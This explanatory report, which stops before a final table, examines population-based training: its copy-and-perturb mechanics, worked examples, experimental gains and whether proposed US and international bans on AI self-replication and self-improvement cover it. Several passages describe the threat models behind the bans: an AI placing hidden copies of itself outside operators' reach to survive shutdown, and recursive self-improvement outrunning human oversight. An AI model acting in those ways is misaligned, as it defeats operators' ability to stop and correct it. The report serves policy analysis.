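# Population-based training under bans on AI self-replication and self-improvement

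## The practice and the proposed bans in outline

Population-based training (PBT) is a method of training neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI. Several models are trained in parallel. At intervals a program compares their scores, overwrites the weaker models with copies of the stronger ones, and slightly changes the copies' training settings. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind introduced the method in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) as an efficient way to find good settings. They noted that it takes many ideas from genetic algorithms, programs that imitate biological evolution.

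Since 2024, scientists, campaigners and legislators have proposed bans on AI systems that copy or improve themselves. Read literally, several of these proposals seem to describe PBT, in which models are copied, the copies are changed, and the best are copied again. Jaderberg and colleagues even describe an under-performing model as "replacing itself with a better performing model". In fact, ordinary code that the researchers wrote before the run began reads the scores and copies the better models. The networks learn tasks such as translating sentences or playing Atari games, and have no means of copying anything.

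In September 2025 the organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a petition for international prohibitions on the most dangerous kinds of AI, presented it on the discussion forum LessWrong. One reader objected that a ban on autonomous self-replication was too broad, because evolutionary algorithms already contain replicating entities and run harmlessly today. Another replied that such replication stays contained, that people can usually stop the program with a few commands, and that it differs from a virus spreading through the internet. Both had a point, because the objection concerns what the ban's wording covers and the reply concerns its purpose. If the wording covers more than the purpose requires, operators of harmless runs have to rely on the regulator's judgement.

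### Weights, settings, checkpoints and scores

A neural network turns an input, such as an English sentence, into an output, such as a German one, through a long series of simple calculations. Its weights are the numbers that determine the result, and a large language model has billions of them. Copying a model therefore means copying these numbers. Running the copy also requires suitable software and a machine.

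A training run is the process that finds good weights for a network. The training program gives the network some examples, measures its error, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. In the simplest version, the new weight equals the old weight minus the learning rate times the slope, where the slope is the rate at which the error grows as the weight grows. If a weight is 0.80 and the slope is 2, a learning rate of 0.01 moves the weight to 0.78, while a learning rate of 0.1 moves it to 0.60.

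The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting of the training process that these corrections do not adjust. Another common hyperparameter is the number of examples the program handles at a time. Someone has to choose these values, and Jaderberg and colleagues point out that a run can take weeks or months and that bad hyperparameters can ruin it. The best value may also change during the run.

Engineers regularly save the model's weights during a training run. They use these saved versions, called checkpoints, to resume after a crash or to compare the model at different stages. Ordinary training therefore already produces a series of copies of the model, and an unqualified ban on "copying" would apply even to backups.

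An evaluation score measures how well a model performs on a test at a given moment, such as the share of questions it answers correctly or the points it wins in a game. It need not be the quantity that training directly reduces or increases. In the translation experiments of Jaderberg and colleagues, PBT compared models by BLEU, which measures how closely a machine's translation matches human ones, but the step-by-step corrections inside each model used a different measure. Writers who use evolutionary terms call this score "fitness".

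Researchers looking for good hyperparameters have traditionally either started many runs at once with different settings and kept the best, which uses computing power on runs that are going badly, or tried one run after another, which takes a long time. PBT also starts many runs at once. Each model in the population, called a member, has its own weights and hyperparameters. From time to time, a weak member receives copies of a stronger member's weights and hyperparameters. A program called the outer loop then alters the copied hyperparameters, and training continues. The number of members stays constant because every copy overwrites an existing member. PBT produces a trained model and a record of how its hyperparameters changed during training, and according to Jaderberg and colleagues it takes no more elapsed time than a single run.

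### What the two kinds of ban aim to prevent

Bans on replication are aimed at autonomous replication, in which an AI system makes working copies of itself by its own actions and without human authorisation. The reason, according to the World Economic Forum (2025), is that self-replication undermines human control. Hardly anyone worries about ordinary copying, such as a company running the same weights on many machines to offer a language model to the public.

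Operators stop a system by switching off the machines it runs on, which works only if they know where all those machines are. If the system has placed a working copy of itself on a server they don't know about, that copy survives the shutdown and can make more copies. The Global Call's organisers also list, beside their replication example, a closely related prohibition on AI systems that people cannot immediately terminate after losing meaningful control of them. Both prohibitions are meant to prevent a population of copies that nobody can find or switch off. By that standard, one unauthorised copy on an outside server is more serious than ten thousand overwritten members inside a closed computing cluster.

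Bans on self-improvement address a different concern, recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. The term "self-improvement" is also too broad on its own, since every successful training run improves a model. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes RSI as models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty* quotes a simpler description from Representative Khanna, a California Democrat who wants a treaty against RSI: "It's AI that can train itself." He added that nobody can build such a system at present and that governments should act before anyone can.

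The fear is of an accelerating loop in which a more capable model does research faster, so the next model arrives sooner, and eventually people cannot examine one generation before the next is at work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports researchers' warnings that such systems could become hard to monitor, control and align with human goals. In the same article, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, says models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding but could do so soon. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were already improving nearly twice as fast with AI assistance. That figure measures research run by humans with AI help, which is some way short of the closed loop that the bans describe. Still, it explains why Amodei (2026), in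 *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues for slowing the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing the risks has time to keep up.

### The proposals and their legal status

The list below gives the main proposals by date, with their status at the start of December 2026. Some would ban replication or self-improvement outright. The list includes others because governments and companies are considering them as alternatives.

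- March 2024: the Beijing statement. After a two-day meeting described in FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), a group of scientists published IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024); the initials stand for International Dialogues on AI Safety. It opposes AI systems able to copy or improve themselves without human approval and assistance. It is not law. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, marks it as "enacted", but no legislature had any part in it.

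- March 2025: the World Economic Forum's examples of red lines. A rule against autonomous self-copying is among them. The article explicitly declines to recommend that regulators adopt every line it lists, and it has no legal force.

- September 2025: the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The text of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments for an international agreement by the end of 2026 and contains no clause on replication. The organisers offer a ban on unauthorised replication and significant self-improvement only as an example, and say that the campaign does not endorse particular red lines. It is a petition.

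- September 2026: the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced S. 5493 on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced H.R. 10538 the next day. As The Standard reports, the House bill would also pause the training of systems above a threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations until a new federal department was staffed and had safety rules in place. Casar says that the bill targets RSI. Both bills went to committee, and neither is law.

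- September 2026: the Human Control Over AI Act. Khanna announced on 28 September that he planned to introduce it. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, describes a ban on self-improving AI that would last until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties. It is a legislative plan and not law.

- September 2026: the White House accord. The heads of several large AI companies signed it with President Trump. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), it is voluntary and relies largely on measures such as internal and external auditors.

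- Second half of 2026: the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. This House bill, which the Office of Rep. Whitesides presents as a response to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, would have a federal standards agency track AI self-improvement. It would not prohibit it, and it too is only a bill.

- November 2026: Anthropic's waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out this commitment alongside principles for legislation, and recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. The commitment is voluntary. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate; over six generations of models, the number he assumes for the sake of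 argument, the waits would add up to 84 days.

Britain has its own proposal. In September, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that bills in both countries sought to ban superintelligent systems.

So nothing on this list yet legally requires an American developer to avoid replication or self-improvement. That could change, though probably not quickly. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, find it unclear what form any AI legislation will take, and the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects divided government to leave its scope and timing uncertain. Bills that have not passed lapse when the old Congress ends in January 2027, so sponsors would have to reintroduce them, perhaps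 in different words. Anyone planning a training run that will last into 2027 would therefore benefit from considering the purpose of these texts as well as their current wording.

### Five questions about any run

Runs described as "population-based training" can differ in whether a ban's wording covers them and whether they pose the danger the ban is meant to prevent. To decide both points for a particular run, a judge needs answers to five questions.

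1. Who decides to copy? In the method of Jaderberg and colleagues, a rule that people wrote in advance triggers each copy. A developer could hand that decision to a language model instead. Human involvement also comes in degrees: a person may approve every copy, approve the whole run once at the start, or sign whatever the system proposes. One reader of the Global Call's launch post raised this last case, doubting that a human who merely rubber-stamps an AI's decisions would slow dangerous development by much.

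2. What is copied? It may be the weights of a small network that plays a single video game, or those of a highly capable language model. The copy may also include the software, instructions, stored memory and passwords that the model needs in order to act. Weights alone do nothing until something runs them.

3. Where does the copy go? It may overwrite another member on a machine that the operator controls and has recorded, or it may land on a computer outside the operator's reach. The total number of copies matters too, and whether anyone has a complete list of them.

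4. What can the copy do there? A member that can only return translations to a scoring program has no way to copy itself further. A member with an internet connection and permission to start programs on other machines may have one, even if it sits in the same cluster and arrived there by the same procedure.

5. Who sets the goal and the range of changes? Researchers using PBT choose the evaluation score, and they choose which hyperparameters may vary and how new values arise. The answer changes if a model in the run can rewrite the score or add new things to vary. Khanna's plan, as Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* describes it, is aimed at AI that can improve itself and modify its objectives without human input, so a judge applying it would need to know who can edit the file that defines the score.

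## How a population run copies, changes and selects models

Jaderberg and colleagues described population-based training as a loop of five operations: step, eval, ready, exploit and explore. Each member has a separate process (a running program with its own share of the hardware) that repeats this loop. Step and eval are ordinary training and testing, which a single run also needs. The other three connect the members. Ready determines when a process may compare its member with the others, exploit determines whether it copies a better one, and explore determines which settings the copy trains with.

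### The five operations

Let θ (theta) stand for a member's weights and h for its hyperparameters. In the step operation, the process corrects the weights once:

θ ← step(θ | h)

The arrow means that the result takes the place of the old weights, and the bar means that the correction depends on h.

In the eval operation, the process measures how good the current weights are. Jaderberg and colleagues write Q for the measure that researchers actually care about. The objective is to find the weights θ* at which this measure is largest, which "argmax" expresses:

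θ* = argmax eval(θ)

A measure Q such as BLEU usually has no gradient that the training program can use, so members train on a substitute, Q̂, which should rise and fall roughly with Q. The outer loop then compares the members on Q.

Because the best h can change during a run, the full choice for a run of T steps is a sequence of settings, one for each step, and the ideal sequence is

h* = argmax eval(optimise(θ | h))

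where optimise stands for all T steps one after another. Trying every sequence is hopeless. With ten candidate learning rates and six stretches of training, each with its own rate, there are already a million sequences, and each needs a complete training run. Researchers therefore tend to keep h constant or fix a simple schedule in advance, such as a steadily falling learning rate. PBT tries out settings for short stretches on partly trained models and builds up a sequence as it goes.

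The ready operation delays comparison until a member has trained for enough steps since its last change, because new settings need time to show their effect. Jaderberg and colleagues waited 2,000 steps in their translation experiments, 5,000 with image-generating networks, and between one million and ten million moves in games.

In the exploit operation, the process reads the other members' scores and either leaves its own member unchanged or overwrites its weights and hyperparameters with those of a better member. The member copied from is the donor, and the member overwritten is the recipient. Explore then changes the copied hyperparameters. In the 2017 algorithm, explore happens only after a copy, so a member that keeps its weights also keeps its hyperparameters. The process evaluates the new state, records it where the other processes can read it, and returns to the step operation. When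 training ends, the researchers take the member with the highest score.

### An example with two members

Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate the loop with a problem small enough to calculate by hand. The "model" has only two weights, θ0 and θ1, and its score is

Q = 1.2 − (θ0² + θ1²)

The highest possible score is 1.2, when both weights are zero. The training program does not have this formula. It can only raise the substitute

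Q̂ = 1.2 − (h0θ0² + h1θ1²)

in which h0 and h1 are the hyperparameters. With h = [1, 0], training corrects θ0 and ignores θ1. With h = [0, 1], it does the reverse. Both members start at [0.9, 0.9], and every four steps the weaker one may copy the stronger.

In this worked variation on the original example, member A starts with h = [1, 0], member B starts with h = [0, 0.5], and the learning rate is 0.1. The original starts B with h = [0, 1], which would give both members equal scores after the first round; the change makes one member fall behind. Each step multiplies θ0 by 1 − 0.2h0 and θ1 by 1 − 0.2h1. Over four steps, A's first weight shrinks from 0.9 to 0.369 (a factor of 0.8⁴), and B's second weight shrinks from 0.9 to 0.590 (a factor of 0.9⁴).

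| Stage | Hyperparameters | Weights at the end | Score Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, both members | | [0.900, 0.900] | −0.420 |
| Round 1, member A | [1, 0] | [0.369, 0.900] | 0.254 |
| Round 1, member B | [0, 0.5] | [0.900, 0.590] | 0.041 |
| Round 2, member A | [1, 0] | [0.151, 0.900] | 0.367 |
| Round 2, member B, after copying A | [0, 1] | [0.369, 0.369] | 0.928 |

B has the lower score after the first round, so it is the recipient. Its process loads A's weights and hyperparameters, and explore then draws new hyperparameters, which happen to be [0, 1]. Explore can't multiply the old values by a factor instead, because a zero would stay zero. In the second round, B starts from A's progress on one weight, trains the weight that A ignored, and reaches 0.928.

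On its own, A could never score above 0.39 however long it trained, because its settings keep θ1 at 0.9, which lowers its score by 0.81 points. B's original settings have the same limit. Plain parallel search would start with the same two members and settings as PBT, but it would train both to the end without any exchange, so its best result would be at most 0.39.

Most of the gain in this example comes from copying weights. B would have reached 0.715 if it had taken A's weights and kept its own settings of [0, 0.5], but only 0.332 if it had kept its own weights and switched to [0, 1]. Jaderberg and colleagues found the same pattern in their version, where changing the hyperparameters added only a little. Some variation is still necessary. If B had also copied A's hyperparameters and the explore step had left them unchanged, the two members would have become identical and stayed below 0.39.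 The example suits the method unusually well because each member solves one half of the problem and the halves fit together, which shouldn't be expected of real networks.

In the third round, A has the lower score, so the roles reverse and A's process copies B. Which network is the donor depends only on how the two rank when they are compared.

### Rules for choosing a donor

Jaderberg and colleagues tried three rules for the exploit step. Under truncation selection, the process ranks all members by score. If its member is in the bottom 20 percent, it picks a donor at random from the top 20 percent. In a population of 40, each of the lowest eight can receive the weights of any of the highest eight, while the other 32 carry on training.

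Under a binary tournament, the process training each member picks another member at random and copies it if that member's score is higher. Even the second-best member can lose its weights if it is paired with the best. To guard against luck, t-test selection compares the last ten game scores of the current member with those of a randomly chosen one. The process copies the other member only if its average is higher and a statistical test finds the difference too large to put down to chance.

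Variants of the method differ in how much they do to keep the population varied. In *Hypernetwork-Based Augmentation*, Chen and Chang (2020) describe one in which the single best model overwrites all the others at every exchange. This spreads a good result at once but leaves no other models to fall back on if the result was a fluke. Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues (2023) did more to preserve variety in *DexPBT*, which trained simulated robot arms to pick up and turn objects. They allowed no exchange during the first 200 million simulated steps, so that copies of one lucky member could not fill the population early. After that, the bottom 30 percent received copies from the top 30 percent, and the middle 40 percent kept their weights but continued training with altered hyperparameters.

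The choice is harder with language models because testing them is slow, so researchers use small tests, whose scores fluctuate. For this reason, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, designed a stricter rule in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*. They trained populations of a small language model, Qwen3.5, by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a checker marks the attempt, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Their main experiment on logic puzzles (hereafter the eight-member run) gave each member its own machine with four graphics processors. Copying decisions were based on a test of 229 puzzles, with two attempts at each.

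In the eight-member run, a process can keep its member as it is after a test, perturb the hyperparameters, or replace the weights. Only the two lowest-ranking members can be changed. The process measures how far its member's score is below the best one. It replaces the weights if the gap exceeds both the standard deviation of the scores (a measure of their spread) and 5 percent of the best score. If the gap is smaller than that but still exceeds both a tenth of the standard deviation and 2 percent of the best score, it perturbs the hyperparameters. For example, if the best member solves 75 percent of the puzzles and the standard deviation is 2 percentage points, a low-ranking member below 71.25 percent receives new weights, one between 71.25 and 73.5 percent keeps its weights and gets new hyperparameters, and one above 73.5 percent continues training unchanged.

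The process then draws the donor at random from a pool of the current top three members and up to ten stored records from earlier in the run whose scores match or beat the current best. The donor can therefore be a file that has had no training for hours, or even an earlier state of the recipient. The process waits at least 30 minutes before first changing a new member, and at least 40 minutes and two further rounds of training before changing it again.

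The ranking has one exception. If training or testing crashes, or no new test result arrives for two and a half hours, the program that supervises the member forces a replacement or a perturbation regardless of the score. Xu and colleagues wrote this instruction in advance, like the rest, but someone who audits such a run may find copies that were not triggered by a poor score.

### Rules for changing hyperparameters

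Jaderberg and colleagues used two methods of exploring. Perturbing randomly multiplies each hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2, so a learning rate of 0.0010 becomes 0.0008 or 0.0012. For image-generating networks, they used larger changes, with factors of 0.5 and 2. Perturbing stays close to settings that have just done well. Resampling draws a new value for a hyperparameter from the range the researchers chose at the start, which can move it out of a bad region in one jump but discards the run's progress in tuning it.

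Only numerical settings can be multiplied by a factor. In *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* (2019), Li, Dalibard and colleagues changed settings chosen from a list by drawing a new option at random. For numbers limited to certain values, they moved to the next value up or down.

The eight-member run mixes the settings of donor and recipient before it changes them. For each hyperparameter, the recipient has an equal chance of keeping its own value or taking the donor's. The process then alters each one with a probability of 20 percent, multiplying or dividing numbers by a random factor between 1.1 and 1.5 and flipping yes-or-no settings. It can even change the formula that turns marks into corrections, for which the researchers provided two options. They also set a permitted range for every hyperparameter, such as 0.00000001 to 0.001 for the learning rate, and the process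 keeps values within it. To create some initial variety, Xu and colleagues applied the same random changes to five of the eight members before training started.

Hyperparameters can include part of the goal. Petrenko and colleagues trained simulated robots with a reward that had several components, such as a bonus for lifting the object and a larger one for bringing it to the right position, and they let the explore step change the size of each. In one run with two arms, the success bonus started at 1,000 and ended at about 1,323 in the best member. The outer loop compared members by a score based on how precisely and how many times in a row the robot succeeded, and the researchers' definition of that score stayed fixed. A member's training reward can therefore change during a run while the selection criterion does not, so anyone asking who sets the goal has to check both.

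A fixed standard can also favour short-term gains, because PBT compares members on their present scores. Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, point out that lowering the learning rate usually improves the score at once, even where a higher rate would lead to a better model in the end. PBT therefore tends to favour the early reduction.

### Runs without a central program

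In the 2017 design, the processes coordinate through a shared data store, without a central manager. The store can be an ordinary folder that all of them can read and write. Each process periodically saves its member's checkpoint and score there. When its member is ready, the process reads the other members' scores and applies the exploit rule. If the rule requires a copy, the process loads the donor's checkpoint from the store.

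The processes in Petrenko and colleagues' system communicate only through such a folder. If one machine fails, the rest continue and use the last checkpoint it saved. A member that starts late would look weak beside members that have trained more, so its process compares it with older checkpoints from when they had the same amount of training.

The eight-member run works much the same way, but it compares members at equal running times. Changed hyperparameters can make one training step many times slower than another, so comparing members after equal numbers of steps would favour those that use more computing power. A recipient keeps its own running time when it copies a donor's weights. Its process also ignores members whose latest usable result is more than two hours behind.

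Li and colleagues instead used a central controller. Each worker trains for a short period, reports a score and requests its next task. The controller then assigns the checkpoint to start from and the hyperparameters to use. They argued that leaving these decisions to the workers causes problems on shared clusters, where more urgent jobs can interrupt a worker at any time, and rules out decisions that require information about the whole population. Petrenko and colleagues' runs coped well with the loss of one or a few members, which weakens the argument about interruptions.

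"Decentralised" therefore describes where the decision rule runs. With a controller, one program applies the rule to every member, while with a shared folder, eight processes each apply the same rule to their own member. The same people write the outer loop in both designs.

### A ledger of the copying

The table sets out what a copy involves in the two-member example and in the eight-member run.

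| Entry | Two-member example | Eight-member run |
|---|---|---|
| Members before and after | 2 and 2 | 8 and 8, with 82 replacements in between |
| What the copy overwrites | B's weights and hyperparameters | The recipient's weights, the training program's notes on recent corrections, and on average half of the hyperparameters |
| What fetches the weights | The process that trains B | The process that trains the recipient |
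| What the donor network does | Nothing; its own training continues | Nothing; it may exist only as a stored file |
| What decides | The lower score | Fixed thresholds and a random draw, or a crash |

The number of members stays constant, but the number of stored files changes. In the eight-member run, every record is kept until the end. Li and colleagues had to write a routine that deletes old checkpoints before they fill the disks. The exploit rule can also load a stored checkpoint back into a running member. Counting running models will give a very different number from counting copies on disk for the same run.

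The copied weights can also be a small part of the model. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a comparatively small set of additional weights. All eight members shared the same original, so the only weights that differed between donor and recipient were the additional ones.

A network's answers affect what happens to it only through the marks they receive, which make up its score. No answer to a puzzle can name a donor, start a copy or change a threshold. A fixed program marked the logic puzzles. In another of the researchers' experiments, which used simulated e-mail and calendar tasks, a language model judged part of the answers, so a model's output did enter the score. The rule that turned scores into copies was the same in both.

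Published descriptions of the procedure are often imprecise. Jaderberg and colleagues describe a weak model as "replacing itself", and Petrenko and colleagues describe an agent as "replacing self with a copy of another agent". In *Isaac Lab* (2025), which describes a simulation framework for robot training, the strong members "share their weights" with the weak ones. All three phrases refer to the same event, in which a process reads a file and loads it over the weights it was training. The confusion comes from words like "agent" and "member", which cover both the network and the program that trains it. An agent does replace its network with a copy of another if "agent" means the program, but the claim that it replaces itself is false if "agent" means the network. Engineers seldom need this distinction, but a lawyer reading these descriptions alongside a ban on self-replication does.

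### Inheritance, variation and selection

PBT has the three ingredients of evolution: copies inherit the donor's weights, random changes to the hyperparameters create variation, and selection is based on the score. Unlike an organism, a network in a PBT run does not carry the machinery for its own reproduction, and each new copy replaces an existing member instead of adding to the population. The selection is also closer to breeding than to natural selection, because people choose the standard for scoring the networks.

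PBT differs most from biological evolution in how it produces variation. Genetic mutation randomly alters the inherited material itself. Some programs do the same to networks, making random changes to the weights, testing the results and keeping the best. PBT changes the weights through ordinary training and makes random changes only to the settings. *Lamarckian Evolution of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) explains that most researchers gave up evolving weights directly because ordinary training is more efficient for the large networks now in use. However, the variant that Chen and Chang describe also adds random noise to the copied weights, so a method called "population-based training" may still mutate the weights.

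Jaderberg and colleagues apply the word "Lamarckian" to earlier methods in which networks inherit weights while their hyperparameters evolve, which nearly describes PBT. The naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck held that parents pass on what they acquire during their lives. Biologists have abandoned the theory, but programmers can implement this kind of inheritance in software. *Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect in Evolutionary Neural Networks*, by Castillo, Arenas and colleagues, compares two ways of combining training with evolution. In the Lamarckian version, the program saved the trained weights back into the population, so the next generation started with what the last one had learned. In the other version, training influenced selection, but the next generation did not inherit the trained weights.

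That second arrangement relies on what biologists call the Baldwin effect, in which individuals that learn well leave more descendants, and the learned behaviour can become innate over generations. It looks Lamarckian, but *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* classes it as purely Darwinian. Castillo and colleagues found that, in classifying glass samples, the Lamarckian version needed 52 generations on average and the Baldwinian version needed 119. Results varied widely between runs, and the two versions ended with nearly equal errors.

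The two-member example shows how much inheriting trained weights helps. B began its second round at [0.369, 0.900], the weights A had reached through training. If B had restarted from the untrained weights of [0.9, 0.9] with only the new settings of [0, 1], it would have finished the round at 0.254 instead of 0.928.

This kind of inheritance reduces the number of lineages in a population. Jaderberg and colleagues drew the complete family tree for two experiments, one with image-generating networks and one with Atari games, and in both, every final member descended from a single initial member. They explain that this was bound to happen eventually. Each copy has one donor and can end another lineage, but no copy can start a new one. Several lineages lasted a long time before only one remained.

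The eight-member run loosens this rule because its donors can come from storage. Suppose a member reaches a high score, later collapses, and receives another member's weights. No running member then carries its lineage, but the record of its best state remains in storage, and a process may load it into a new recipient hours later.

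## What the copying adds, measured in experiments

If a ban covered PBT, developers would lose whatever the method achieves beyond ordinary training. To measure this, researchers compare a population whose members copy one another with the same number of models trained separately for the same time. The equal compute budget matters because 40 separate runs already offer 40 chances of a good result. In some experiments, members change their hyperparameters but never receive each other's weights, which shows what a developer would lose by giving up only the copying.

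### Games, translation and robots

In 2017, Jaderberg and colleagues compared PBT with random search, in which every member draws its hyperparameters at the start and keeps them to the end. On 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional games, the best of 40 members averaged 106 percent of human performance with PBT and 93 percent with random search. On four Atari games, with 80 members, the figures were 181 and 147 percent. The gain in translation was much smaller, from 22.30 to 22.65 BLEU, but the baseline settings there had already been tuned heavily, both by hand and by automated search. For image-generating networks, the Inception score, an automatic measure of image quality and variety, rose from 6.45 to 6.89.

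They also tested parts of the method separately in a small experiment with 20 members on four DeepMind Lab levels. Full PBT beat random search on all four. Members that copied weights but kept their own hyperparameters beat random search on two levels and did worse on the other two. Members that copied and changed hyperparameters but kept their own weights did worse on three of the four, and on one level the score fell from 77.4 to 44.2. A developer would have to use this last version if a ban prohibited only the copying of weights. It may do badly because hyperparameters that suit a well-trained network can be wrong for a weaker one.

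PBT's gains also depend on population size. With ten members, PBT scored below random search on two of the four Atari games, and Jaderberg and colleagues needed 20 to 40 members for consistent gains. Populations of language models are usually smaller, because each member is expensive to train.

PBT's best-known successes came in 2019, when, according to Xu and colleagues, it produced human-level play in the video game Quake III Capture the Flag and grandmaster-level play in StarCraft II. In 2023, Petrenko and colleagues applied PBT to robotics with their DexPBT system, and the *Isaac Lab* framework now includes a version of it. The framework's developers recommend PBT for robots with many joints and for tasks that rarely give a reward, where the results of separate runs vary a lot.

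PBT is still in use there. In *ADEPT*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2026) at the chip company Nvidia and the University of Michigan trained robot arms with many-jointed hands to pick up objects and turn them to a given position. They trained 16 control networks in parallel in simulation, for about 100 hours with one robot and 25 with another. The bottom 40 percent were eligible for replacement or new hyperparameters. A network that received a donor's weights stayed at its own, usually easier, level of difficulty and advanced again from there. *ADEPT* used PBT only for this first stage of training. Its controlled comparisons concern a later stage without PBT, so they can't show how much the copying contributed. In a smaller research use, *Evolving Many Worlds* (2026) applied PBT with 30 members to artificial-life simulations to search for new patterns of behaviour.

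Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025) made a broader comparison with other search methods in *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts*. They gave every method the computing power of eight full training runs, on four image-recognition tasks and four simulated robots, and repeated each experiment eight times. Their own variant of PBT clearly beat random search and two more elaborate methods, even though the competing methods could use varying learning rates.

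They also found that older PBT variants depend heavily on how often the outer loop runs. On one simulated robot, these variants did best with intervals of a tenth or a third of the training budget, and on another with intervals of 1 or about 3 percent of it. Nobody knows the right interval for a new task in advance, and trying four intervals takes four times as much compute as trying one. Published gains for PBT often leave out this extra compute.

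The variant of Chebykin and colleagues restarts the population when progress stalls. Restarting with exact copies of the old weights worked poorly, as did restarting with fresh random weights. It worked much better to give half of the population the old weights, shrunk to a fifth of their size and with random noise added, and to start the other half afresh. Useful inheritance therefore doesn't require an exact copy, which matters to anyone who defines "replication" as producing an identical model.

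A population can also do better for reasons that have little to do with copying. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) describes eight learners that took turns on a changing series of tasks and together used the budget of a single learner. The population outperformed the other reinforcement-learning methods in the study. However, a single learner that made only an eighth of the usual number of updates did about as well on two of the tasks, so the authors attribute the population's advantage to its members making fewer updates each. On a third task, which needs many updates, the population scored 0.98 and the single learner 0.77, so selection and copying may well have helped there.

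### Eight language models against eight separate runs

Xu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on language models. They studied post-training, in which a model already trained on a large body of text is trained further on particular tasks.

Each member had four Nvidia B200 graphics processors and trained for 66 hours, which makes 2,112 processor-hours for a population of eight. The baseline was eight separate runs with the same base model and the same equipment. The researchers had tuned the starting settings by hand over several trial runs, so the separate runs were a strong baseline. They used four benchmarks:

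- Enigmata, the logic puzzles of the eight-member run, with 998 test puzzles.
- Nemotron, a mixture of science questions, competition mathematics, programming and exact instructions, with 512 test tasks.
- Gaia2, in which the model acts as a personal assistant with e-mail, a calendar and other simulated applications. This experiment used a larger model with 9 billion weights instead of 4 billion, and took 90 hours per member, or 2,880 processor-hours.
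- AppWorld, in which the model writes code to operate simulated shopping, music and payment services. It has a normal test with 168 tasks and a harder one with 417.

On all four, the population had a higher average score than the separate runs, both on the tasks that guided copying and on test tasks that did not.

The puzzle experiment also included a population that copied but never changed its hyperparameters. Xu and colleagues ran all three versions twice, once starting from the tuned settings and once from plausible but worse settings. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved during the last fifth of the training time. "Best member" means the member that did best on the separate set of puzzles used for copying decisions.

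| Method | Tuned start, average | Tuned start, best member | Poor start, average | Poor start, best member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate runs | 75.40 | 78.00 | 40.87 | 45.86 |
| Copying alone | 77.73 | 77.76 | 70.07 | 70.47 |
| Full method | 77.59 | 78.12 | 76.40 | 76.74 |

From the tuned start, copying raised the average by a little over two points, and changing the hyperparameters added nothing measurable. Most developers need only one finished model, though, so they would keep only the best member. The full method's best member scored 0.12 points higher than the best of the separate runs, a difference of about one puzzle in the test. A developer with good settings and a task like this one would lose very little under a ban.

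The poor start gave a very different result. It had twice the tuned learning rate, trained four times on each batch of attempts instead of twice, and based each correction on fewer attempts. The separate runs improved at first, then got much worse and never recovered. With copying alone, the population avoided most of this collapse, although every member had the same bad settings. Some members held up longer than others only by chance, and the weakest could copy those members or a good earlier record.

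Changing the hyperparameters then added 6.3 points. The population moved away from the bad settings, and its median learning rate ended at about a quarter of the starting value. Hyperparameter changes therefore help most when the starting settings are bad, but even then copying came with the larger gain, about 29 points. Both figures depend on the order in which copying and hyperparameter changes were added. Xu and colleagues did not test a population that started from the poor settings and changed its hyperparameters without copying. Such a population might also have escaped part of the collapse.

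The 29 points probably also overstate how much a ban would lower scores. The separate runs continued to the end even after collapsing, whereas an engineer watching the scores would stop them. She could then reload each run's own last good checkpoint, lower the learning rate and continue, without transferring anything between members. The experiments didn't test this, so it is unknown how much of the benefit it would recover. It would certainly take more staff time than PBT.

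### Training without inherited weights

A developer who wanted to comply with a ban might use PBT's discoveries without its copying. Xu and colleagues tried one way of doing this on Nemotron. They combined the eight members' final settings into a single set, using the median for numbers and a majority vote for the other options. Then they trained eight new models separately from scratch with this fixed set. The new models did better than the original separate runs but worse than the population.

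This transfer test, however, removes two things at once, because the new models neither copied weights nor changed their settings during training. In the puzzle run, the learning rate rose early and fell later, and the number of attempts per puzzle tended to grow towards the end. If Nemotron's settings followed a similar course, the final ones would have suited only the last part of training. Jaderberg and colleagues found earlier, in their game experiments, that full PBT beat a rerun with its final hyperparameters. A developer could try to replay the whole sequence of settings in a new run, which neither test did. Finding that sequence would still involve copying, so this approach helps only where a ban allows PBT on an experimental model.

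Another experiment comes closer to measuring how much performance is lost without inheritance. Members changed their hyperparameters during training whenever they fell behind, under the same rule as before, but never received anything from another member. In a further version, members started with varied hyperparameters and then trained separately, much like a random search around the tuned settings. The table shows average test scores in percent, with the best member's score in brackets.

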